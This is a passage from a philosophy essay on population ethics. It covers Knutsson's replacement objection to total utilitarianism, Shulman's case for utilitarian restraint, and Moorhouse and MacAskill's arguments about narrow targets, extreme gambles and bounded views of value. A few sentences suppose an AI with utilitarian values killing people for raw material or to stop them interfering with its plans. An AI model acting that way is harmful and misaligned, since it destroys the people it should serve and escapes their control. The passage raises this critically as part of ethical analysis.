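| Suboptimal Earth | Life on Earth goes on | Kills everyone and creates beings with more total welfare | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Paradise | A paradise continues, with no suffering | Kills everyone and creates beings with more total welfare | Traditional |

The new beings in Suboptimal Earth might be genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. In both replacement cases, their total welfare may be only slightly greater than that of the people they replace, so the argument doesn't require the best arrangement of matter to be narrow. A kind of life with 101 units of happiness would be enough if ours had 100.

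Knutsson claims only that these cases give nobody a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, not that they refute either theory. Even if negative utilitarianism approves of killing everyone more often, Knutsson points out that each theory approves in some cases where the other doesn't. Suppose our future would contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, while our replacements would have 1,000 and 400. Traditional utilitarianism favours the killing because happiness minus suffering rises from 60 to 600, but negative utilitarianism opposes it because suffering increases tenfold.

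The two theories also disagree about painlessly killing everyone in a paradise where nobody will ever suffer. The killing would leave the amount of suffering at zero, so negative utilitarianism, as Knutsson defines it, permits it even if it achieves nothing. Traditional utilitarianism forbids the killing if it achieves nothing, but requires it if it would increase total well-being.

Knutsson finds the negative utilitarian's killings less objectionable, because they prevent something bad. The killings that people most readily accept also prevent harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Creating extra happiness doesn't seem a good enough reason to kill. But these examples don't help the negative utilitarian much, because the vet spares the animal severe pain and the officer stops an attacker, whereas the killer in Paradise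 with Suffering kills innocent people who want to live, perhaps to spare them a few headaches.

Knutsson also argues that life on Earth goes so badly overall that its end wouldn't be much of a loss. He cites two experts who rated the welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10, where the most numerous kinds tend to score around −7 or −8. If suffering outweighs happiness, and always will, then Traditional Utilitarian Elimination describes our world, and both theories justify ending it unless something better is possible.

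The parallel therefore holds in the most important respect, since neither theory treats killing as bad in itself. It is much harder to say how often each would recommend killing in practice. Knutsson thinks that killing everyone without replacement is about as likely to one day be best according to negative utilitarianism as killing everyone with replacement is according to traditional utilitarianism. Killing everyone with nuclear weapons or germs would be very difficult, and the wild animals that survived might suffer more. An artificial intelligence that killed everyone might then fill space with new minds, which a negative utilitarian has reason to fear. Knutsson also accepts that a careful, peaceful approach to AI is plausibly best for traditional utilitarians, because a failed attempt to kill and replace everyone could prevent vast amounts of welfare.

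### Why utilitarians might make peace

Shulman, who doesn't call himself a utilitarian, argues that utilitarians have strong practical reasons not to threaten the rest of humanity. People will fight utilitarians if they expect to be killed, but can trade with them if they feel safe. If humanity, when threatened, had an even chance of stopping the utilitarians from building anything, threatening everyone would achieve at most half of the possible value on average, while leaving everyone alone could achieve nearly all of it.

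If the utilitarians only promised to leave people alone, they would have a reason to break that promise once nobody could resist them. Shulman therefore thinks they should modify their ideology and bind themselves in advance. Those who can't reliably change their own minds in this way can visibly avoid seeking unaccountable power, accept scrutiny, and hand power to people with less radical views.

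Knutsson responded by imagining a dictator who has made no binding commitments and is so powerful that he has no tactical reason to consider anyone else's wishes. Shulman thinks that even this dictator would have practical reasons for restraint. He might be living in a simulation built to study his behavior and respond to it. His choice might also be evidence about what dictators on other planets, with other ideologies, will do when facing a similar choice. But Shulman grants that a philosopher could stipulate that none of these reasons apply, and that the dictator would then commit atrocities. He concludes that everyone else should keep such people from getting that much power.

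This is reassuring about what sensible utilitarians would do, but it is a weak defence of their theory. Knutsson objects that the case against killing everyone would depend on complicated speculation about simulations and aliens, which might be mistaken or conflict with later discoveries. He objects similarly to indirect utilitarianism, on which people do the most good by developing a firm disposition not to kill. Killing can still be right on the theory, whatever disposition the agent has. And for some president or dictator, the best disposition might include a readiness to kill when enough welfare is at stake.

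### The price of sparing humanity

On a linear view, leaving existing people alone sacrifices almost no value. The reachable galaxies contain about 2 × 10²¹ stars, so letting humanity keep its solar system would lose at most one part in 2 × 10²¹ of the maximum. This limit holds however much more efficient hedonium is than human life, because the solar system is only that small a share of the available resources. Shulman agrees with Bostrom that refusing people even this much would be ludicrously single-minded and overconfident.

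Traditional utilitarianism still counts giving up the solar system as wrong if nothing is gained in return. The sacrifice is also large in absolute terms, since the Sun gives off enough energy to run 475 trillion times as many human bodies as exist today. A utilitarian who accepts it needs another reason, such as a bargain with other people or doubt about the theory.

The solar system's matter may also be the smallest part of what is at stake. Knutsson suggests that an AI system with utilitarian values might kill people to use them as fuel or raw material, or to stop them from interfering with its plans. If sparing humanity left a one-in-a-million chance that people would later ruin the whole project, the expected loss would be a millionth of the maximum, or 2 × 10¹⁵ times the most that the solar system could be worth. But if trying to kill everyone carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining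 the project, sparing them would be much better. A utilitarian's decision could easily depend on guesses about these two risks.

The offer of a solar system also depends on existing people needing only a small part of the universe. If happy people already live in every reachable galaxy, leaving them all their resources means building nothing else. The value lost then depends on how narrow the target is. If their way of life is 95 per cent as efficient as the best arrangement, sparing them loses 5 per cent of the maximum value, but if it is 2.4 per cent as efficient, the loss is 97.6 per cent. The replacement argument works without narrowness, but narrowness can greatly increase the value lost by refusing to kill.

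### Refusing to kill

Someone can also accept the total view of outcomes and still refuse to kill, because they accept a side constraint. This is a rule against certain means, such as killing innocent people, that applies even when breaking it would lead to a better outcome. In the introduction to Forethought's series, MacAskill writes that the series doesn't require consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. He doesn't claim that we should always maximise the good by whatever means.

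Adding another moral idea to the total view doesn't always stop it from allowing a good world to be destroyed for a better one. Knutsson describes a theory that values beauty as well as welfare and requires people to be courageous. A courageous person could satisfy it by destroying the world and creating a happier, more beautiful one. To forbid this, the theory needs a rule against killing as such. If the only reason for the rule is that killing leads to misery later, Smart's reply to Popper applies here too, because the happier replacements will not be miserable.

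With a real constraint in place, the total view only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It still implies that the world would improve if a painless accident replaced all of us with slightly happier beings. Some people will find that hard to accept, but it is much milder than the conclusion that we have a duty to cause the accident.

We can also imagine a case without killing, in which a civilisation of convinced utilitarians learns to create happier beings and everyone freely agrees to make way for them. This seems far less objectionable than Suboptimal Earth, although the gain in welfare could be the same. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who looks forward to wiser and happier successors taking our place, until every light in the night sky is a blissful robot. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never endorsed killing anyone to bring this about. If everyone's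 consent removes most of the objection, then the objection counts mainly against the duty to maximise welfare, and much less against adding welfare up.

### Seventy heads in a row

The second objection involves risk rather than murder. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if the target is narrow, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many truly wonderful futures, because those futures score less than 0.6 on their scale.

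In their summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that offers a 10 per cent chance of a best-case future and otherwise leads to extinction in a few hundred years. They say intuition strongly favours the utopia. The full essay lowers the chance to 0.001 per cent, and the gamble is still better on a linear view.

The arithmetic isn't close. A civilisation confined to the solar system scores at most 5 × 10⁻²², even if it uses its star perfectly. The gamble has one chance in 100,000 of a future worth 1, so its score is 10⁻⁵. Dividing one by the other gives

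10⁻⁵ / (5 × 10⁻²²) = 2 × 10¹⁶.

On the linear view, the gamble is therefore worth at least 20 quadrillion times as much as the utopia, even though it ends in extinction 99,999 times out of 100,000. Since the people of common-sense utopia use very little of the Sun's energy, the ratio is probably closer to 10²⁷. Even with the more generous score for the utopia, it would be better on this view to give up a hundred billion happy people for a chance at the best feasible future as small as the chance of a fair coin landing heads seventy times in a row.

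MacAskill discussed a similar gamble in the online *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025). It gives up a utopia lasting about five billion years, until the end of the Sun's red giant phase, for a one in 10²² chance of an ideal society around every reachable star. He called this the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism.

### Whether small probabilities are to blame

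Tyler John, a philosopher and philanthropic adviser, asked MacAskill whether he was really rejecting fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome can be better than a guaranteed decent one. If so, the total view might rank outcomes correctly when they are certain, and the mistake would be to multiply enormous values by tiny probabilities.

MacAskill replied that the problem arises even without tiny probabilities or astronomically large differences in size. He imagined choosing between common-sense utopia around a single star for certain and a 10 per cent chance of a utopia 20 times as large, around 20 stars, with extinction otherwise. The gamble has twice the expected total, since 0.1 × 20 = 2, but he still finds choosing it problematic.

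This example makes it hard to solve the problem by ignoring tiny probabilities. Excluding the 0.001 per cent gamble would mean ignoring a one in 100,000 chance, which is higher than the chance that a seat belt will save your life on any particular journey. A rule that did this still wouldn't exclude MacAskill's 10 per cent chance.

We could instead keep the total view's ranking of outcomes that are certain, but make value rise more slowly than the total when we compare gambles. Taking square roots would not be nearly enough, because a perfect solar system would then be only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ times as good as the best feasible future, and the 0.001 per cent gamble would still be about 450,000 times as good as the solar system. We would need roughly the 21st root to make the solar system about as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future. Doubling the size of a happy civilisation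 would then increase its value by only about 3 per cent. Anyone who does this must also reject at least one of the axioms that Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber use to derive expected total welfare.

A ceiling on value would also avoid the worst gambles. MacAskill told John that the future can matter far more than the present century without value being proportional to the number of happy people. But he said that views on which extra people add less and less value are "really problematic", and that he has no positive view he is excited about. John replied that it would be strange if a trillion people were wonderful but any more added nothing.

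### Hoping and choosing

Part of the discomfort may come from how bleak a low score sounds. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse points out that our own world, even without all its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. He is right that a low score doesn't make a future bleak, but this doesn't make the gamble easier to accept. People are so reluctant to risk common-sense utopia because it is wonderful by definition.

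Moorhouse and MacAskill's distinction between hoping for a gamble and choosing it is more relevant. Under that distinction, a government could refuse to stake common-sense utopia on a one-in-100,000 chance without disputing the linear view's ranking.

A reader in the thread, who leans towards hedonistic utilitarianism, raised a more practical version of the objection. Forethought compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an island. The reader thought of society as a ship already moving through better and worse waters, and asked why anyone should aim for an island they will probably miss when they could improve the ship.

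Moorhouse distinguished two worries. One is that the plan most likely to produce a great future may be worse on average than a more modest plan. For example, a plan with a 2 per cent chance of the best future, and extinction otherwise, has an expected score of 0.02. A plan that guarantees a future worth 0.03 is better, even though it has no chance of producing a great one. Moorhouse thought this worry was reasonable, and gave the example of a plan to centralise power and hope that whoever holds it makes the right decisions. He said that nobody needs to maximise the chance of a great future at all costs, because aiming for one is only a rule of thumb for finding plans with a high expected value.

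The other worry is that the plan with the highest expected value might be a long shot that usually ends badly. Moorhouse was sympathetic to this too, and answered that such a plan may not be the right one to choose. He also hopes that aiming for great futures and making gradual improvements will require similar actions in practice. For instance, concentrating power looks bad for both. The reader mentioned Gerald Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, which discusses cases where the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

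Separating hope from choice doesn't settle what to hope for. If nobody had to choose, and either the gamble or common-sense utopia was about to happen naturally, many people would surely still hope for the utopia. Lukas Gloor, who also took part in Tremlett's symposium, offered the reason that common-sense utopia preserves continuity for people who already exist, many of whom don't have goals that need vast resources. He said other considerations may matter too, but we may not want them to override what existing people want for themselves and their loved ones. This reason also counts against replacing existing people, even by accident. But accepting it would be a real change to the total view, which gives no extra weight to people because they already exist.

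### Gambling with a full universe

So far the gambles against common-sense utopia have depended mainly on its size. Even if its way of life were already the best possible use of energy, the 0.001 per cent gamble would be 20 quadrillion times as good on a linear view, because the winning future would have the same kind of life around 2 × 10²¹ stars. MacAskill's 10 per cent gamble doesn't involve a better kind of life either. Both objections would therefore hold even if there were no narrow best arrangement.

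When the sure thing is as large as the prize, the objection depends entirely on narrowness. Suppose happy people are certain to fill every reachable galaxy and use all the energy there, and the alternative is a gamble between the best arrangement everywhere and extinction. On the linear view, the gamble is better whenever its chance of success is greater than q, the efficiency of the happy lives as a fraction of the best. If q is 0.9, the 60–40 gamble is not worth taking, because the chance of success would have to be above nine in ten. If q is 0.024, one chance in forty is enough to justify giving up the happy universe.

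Even here, the gamble may seem wrong for a reason other than narrowness. With q at 0.024, a 4.8 per cent chance of the best arrangement doubles the expected total, just as MacAskill's 10 per cent chance of a larger utopia does. Someone who rejects his gamble because it risks so much to double the expected total has the same reason to reject this one, whether the extra value comes from more happy lives or from a better use of the same energy.

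## Whether views with a ceiling on value escape the result

On a bounded view, value has a ceiling, so people who hold one need not risk common-sense utopia for a tiny chance of something far bigger. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that mostly-great futures are as rare on most bounded views as on linear ones, even though it might seem that a civilisation could come close to the ceiling in many different ways. If they are right, narrowness is no reason to give up a linear view for one of these bounded views.

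### A ceiling on the whole universe

The most natural bounded view limits the value of the universe as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the universe is probably much bigger than the part we can observe, and very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. If so, humanity can change the total value by only a tiny fraction. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so if value rises smoothly with resources, twice the resources add almost exactly twice the value within humanity's reach.

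Suppose the value of the universe is X/(X + 0.01), where X is the amount of good in it, and humanity can add at most 1 unit of good. If the rest of the universe contains no good, adding half a unit achieves 99 per cent of the value humanity could add. If the rest already contains a million units, adding half a unit achieves almost exactly 50 per cent.

Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for many views that don't simply add up value. If enough people are unaffected by a choice, average utilitarianism ranks the options as a critical-level view would. For example, suppose a trillion people elsewhere have an average welfare of 2. Adding a thousand people at 3 raises the average by about a billionth, and adding two thousand raises it by about twice as much. Each new person counts for the amount by which their welfare exceeds 2, and these amounts add up. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real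 background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice. If so, there is still a best arrangement after switching from totals to averages.

Whether a small contribution is nearly linear depends on the shape of the curve, however. Take the function

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/2),

which rises towards 1 and has already reached 0.92 when x is 5. If the rest of the universe contains 1,000 units of good, humanity's x units add

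f(1,000 + x) − f(1,000) = e^(−500) × f(x).

This number is tiny, but the factor e^(−500) is the same for every option, so the options compare as they would in an empty universe. Adding 5 units still achieves 92 per cent of the most that humanity could ever add. A view with a ceiling on the value of the whole universe can therefore count a wide range of futures as close to the best, but it also gives great weight to losses. If humanity made the universe worse by 10 units, the loss would be 147 times the most it could ever add. If the best future carried a risk of about 1 in 150 of that loss, and were otherwise certain, it would be no better than extinction.

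MacAskill's Saturation View, which discounts repeated experiences, also puts an upper limit on total achievable value, as Forethought notes in its newsletter. But if there are trillions of trillions of kinds of experience and all count equally, a civilisation has to create about half of them to get halfway to the limit.

### A ceiling on what humanity adds

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider views that put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. If that ceiling is low enough to reach, scale can make up for inefficiency. Suppose one solar system of happy people gets halfway to the ceiling. A civilisation that used every reachable star at a billionth of that efficiency would still produce as much good as trillions of such solar systems, and would practically reach the ceiling.

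A view doesn't need a strict ceiling to escape the result. If value rose with the logarithm of the amount of good, filling 10²² star systems at 1 per cent efficiency would achieve 20/22, or 91 per cent, of the value of filling them perfectly. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside because they think the views keep most of the problems of linear ones, such as the extreme gambles.

A view that looks only at the difference humanity makes can favour an option that is plainly worse for the universe. Suppose aliens elsewhere have either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. Plan A adds 10 units in either case. Plan B adds 21 if the aliens have none, and 1 if they have 10. The universe ends up with 10 or 20 units under plan A, and 11 or 21 under plan B, at the same odds. Plan B seems clearly better. But a view that applies f to humanity's contribution gives plan A a value of 0.99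 and plan B an expected value of only 0.70. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this as a major problem, because it violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a plan is better if it gives better odds of a good universe.

### Ten goods and one bad

Most futures will also contain some bad things, such as lives of suffering. A bounded view can count goods and bads separately, by applying its function f to the total goods g and the total bads b and then subtracting, which gives f(g) − f(b). Or it can count them jointly, by subtracting b from g before applying f, which gives f(g − b).

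| Goods | Bads | Value if counted separately | Value if counted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

With separate counting, five goods and no bads are better than ten goods and one bad. The curve is almost flat by the tenth good, which adds only 0.004, while the first bad subtracts 0.39. Joint counting reverses the order, because the one bad cancels only one of the ten goods.

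The last two rows show that, under separate counting, doubling a world that contains ten times as much good as bad lowers its value from 0.60 to 0.37.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate counting more natural. A reader who commented on MacAskill and finm's summary found it implausible, partly because it is hard to say whether to count moments, whole lives or galaxies. Someone who has ten units of joy and one of pain contributes ten goods and one bad if moments are the unit, but a single good of 9 if lives are. If lives are the unit, a universe in which every life is worth living contains no bads at all, even if people have many headaches. So separate counting penalises happy civilisations heavily only if the unit is small enough for their minor troubles to count as bads.

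### One part in 10²²

Moorhouse and MacAskill show that when goods and bads have separate ceilings, a tiny share of bads can keep a future from being mostly great. They suppose that common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the ceiling on goods, and that an equal amount of bads gets equally far towards the ceiling on bads. They then imagine a civilisation around all the reachable stars, which they put at 10²², with one part in 10²² of it bad instead of good. That is one star system's worth of bads, which subtracts at least 0.5. Since the goods can't add more than 1, the total is at most 0.5, too low for the future to be mostly great.

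For comparison, one part in 10²² of the world's wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is four millionths of a cent. (Their note says less than a ten-millionth of a cent, but the figure fits a ten-millionth of a dollar.)

The same proportion of bad lowers value much less in a small civilisation than in a large one. Suppose one star system's worth of good gets exactly halfway to the ceiling, and 1 per cent of every civilisation is bad. If goods and bads are counted separately, a civilisation of ten star systems has a value of 0.93, one of a hundred has 0.50, and one of a thousand has 0.001. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the target narrow because they expect humanity to settle a great many stars if it survives. If humanity were likely to stop at ten, the same view would be quite easy to satisfy.

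A higher ceiling would also help. Suppose that using a tenth of the reachable resources perfectly would get a civilisation halfway to the ceiling. A civilisation that used everything could then be mostly great with just under 10 per cent of its resources producing bads, or with no bads and only a tenth of the best efficiency. Inefficiency matters less on this view than on a linear one, and bads matter far less than on a view where a single solar system can get halfway to the ceiling. But a perfect solar system would again be worth almost nothing, so, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, a ceiling that high no longer fits the intuition that common-sense utopia is close to ideal.

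The views so far also put a ceiling on how much bads can count, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find implausible. On the separate view, a world with 100 bads and no goods is already practically as bad as possible. Adding a million more bads would make almost no difference, so the view would accept them in exchange for a tenth of a good. Similarly, in a world with 20 more bads than goods, the joint view would favour a gamble with equal chances of adding 20 goods or any number of bads, because the world can hardly get worse.

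Separate counting becomes even stricter, though, if bads have no ceiling. Doubling the suffering always doubles the loss, while goods can never add more than 1 in total. In a large enough civilisation, even one part in 10²² of suffering would be far too much, and no amount of happiness could make up for it.

### A vast world balanced at zero

Joint counting doesn't have this problem. If goods outweigh bads by even a few solar systems' worth, the future's value is close to the ceiling, even if it contains an enormous amount of suffering.

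Moorhouse and MacAskill think this leads to another strange result. Suppose a universe contains a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to balance them, so that the whole is worth no more than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the total from zero to at least half the maximum, making the universe mostly great. If each galaxy has 10¹¹ stars, the utopia occupies less than one part in 10¹⁷ of what exists.

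Part of what seems strange here also follows from a linear view, on which the million galaxies of suffering cancel out completely and the added utopia is the only net good in the universe. The ceiling adds the judgement that this small net good is most of what anyone could hope for. Someone who finds it hard to accept that so much suffering can be cancelled has an objection to both views.

The same reader suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. Adding one happy solar system to the balanced universe would barely change average welfare, so the universe's value would stay near zero. MacAskill replied that this is the simplest kind of variable-value view, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed. MacAskill agreed that it avoids the sudden jump, but said that it violates separability and is still linear in practice unless it is applied only to the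 difference humanity makes.

A ceiling on the value of population size may not widen the range of near-best arrangements. On such a view, once the population is large, only its average welfare matters, so adding more people can't make up for lower welfare. If people in a common-sense utopia have a welfare of 100, and the best possible minds could have 10,000, a universe full of these people would achieve at most 1 per cent of the maximum value.

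Joint counting also tends to favour extinction if bads have no ceiling, or a very distant one. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, a 1 in 10,000 risk of the worst future cancels out a nearly certain best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one exception. Humanity's survival might still be better if aliens would otherwise settle the same region and were even more likely to fill it with suffering.

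### When only suffering counts

Forethought notes that as the ceiling on goods gets lower while bads still count in full, the view approaches strict negative utilitarianism, where goods count for nothing and the best worlds are those without suffering.

A view on which only suffering matters still adds up the independent contributions of each parcel of resources. But no parcel can contribute more than zero, and every parcel without suffering contributes exactly that. A lifeless galaxy, a universe of hedonium and a civilisation of happy people who never suffer therefore tie for best. Since almost all possible arrangements of matter are lifeless, almost all of them are as good as possible on this view, though a hedonist must count them as a waste.

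Adding up value independently across parcels therefore doesn't guarantee a narrow range of best arrangements. The range is narrow for a hedonist because some arrangements produce much more pleasure than others. If a view instead values a quantity with a maximum that ordinary matter already reaches, almost any arrangement is among the best.

The best outcomes may still be very hard to reach, because even a happy civilisation around 10²² stars would probably contain some suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, from some suffering-focused perspectives, any widespread settlement of space might be a catastrophe, and the only good outcome might be to leave most of the cosmos as a nature preserve. But an outcome that narrowly misses the best is only slightly worse than it, as when the only suffering in a universe is a single toothache.

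We can't express these losses on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale. On this view, a painless extinction that left no suffering behind would be as good as any other outcome, so it would have to score both 0 and 1. The view's wide range of best outcomes includes an empty world, which is also why Smart's world-exploder is such a problem for it.

### Equal credence in three views

Few people are certain which of these views is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who is equally confident in three of them: an unbounded view, a view with a ceiling on both sides, and a view with a ceiling only on how good things can get. They give these illustrative values:

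| Future | Unbounded | Ceiling on both sides | Ceiling above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest approach is to average each row. Common-sense utopia then has a value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53, and counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that it would be as good as a 54 per cent chance of the best feasible future, though their own figure of 0.533 rounds to 53 per cent.

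Averaging this way assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption. The discovery that the reachable universe is much larger than cosmologists once thought raised the value of the best feasible future on the unbounded view by a factor of over a billion. To keep that value at 1, this method would have to shrink everything else on that view by the same factor. The discovery alone would then leave the unbounded view with almost no influence on choices between smaller outcomes.

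They suggest comparing the views in pairs instead. The unbounded view and the view with a ceiling only on goods both count bads in full, so they plausibly agree on how bad the worst future is. The two bounded views plausibly agree on how good the best future is. In the table, this means multiplying the unbounded column by 10,000. With the person still equally confident in each view, common-sense utopia then averages about 0.87 and the best feasible future about 3,334. Common-sense utopia therefore scores 0.00026 instead of 0.53, which makes the target much narrower.

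The choice of method also affects which option we should prefer. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If we use the table's best and worst values for the near-best future and the dystopia, the simple average favours the safe option, at 0.53 against −333. The pairwise method favours the ambitious option, at about 1,667 against about 167.

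A third method rescales the views so that each one's values vary by the same amount across a fixed set of possible outcomes. On the essay's assumptions, the safe option then comes out only slightly ahead of the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't want to draw strong conclusions, but they think the more plausible methods give the unbounded view more influence when every option is better than extinction. They also mention the objection that an unbounded view might be better served if its influence were saved for possible worlds where far more value is achievable than in ours, in which case it should have very little influence here.

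### Whether a shared problem is a defence

Defenders of linear and critical-level views can fairly reply that some rival theories have the same problem. Average utilitarianism, and views with a universe-wide ceiling that value approaches slowly, rank humanity's options much as linear and critical-level views do. Their best arrangement is narrow for the same reason, so their supporters can hardly object to linear or critical-level views on that ground.

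The defence is weaker against separate counting. Suppose people in every reachable galaxy live happily at 2.4 per cent of the best efficiency, and nobody suffers. This future scores 0.024 on a linear view, but almost 1 on separate counting with a low ceiling. Now suppose a civilisation spends 99 per cent of its energy on hedonium and 1 per cent on equally intense pain. This future scores 0.98 on the linear view, but almost 0 on separate counting. Mostly-great futures may be rare on both views, but different futures score badly on each. The original objection was that linear views give kind and happy futures a very low score because something else would have produced more happiness. That objection doesn't apply to separate counting when nobody suffers, although it is also hard to believe that a tiny amount of suffering could remove almost all of a future's value.

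Joint counting with a low ceiling avoids the problem entirely, so the defence depends on other reasons to reject it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give several, and its tendency to favour extinction seems the most serious. But someone who is sure that a universe of wonderfully happy people can't be a near-total loss could reasonably treat that as evidence for joint counting, and look for a version with fewer drawbacks.

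The comparison also leaves out rivals that can't rank every pair of gambles, such as Parfit's view that many populations are only imprecisely comparable.

If every plausible view had a narrow target, narrowness would no longer be a reason to prefer the rivals. But it would be no easier to believe, and it might be a reason to have less confidence in all the views, or to doubt an assumption they share, such as that every future has a score between extinction and the best.
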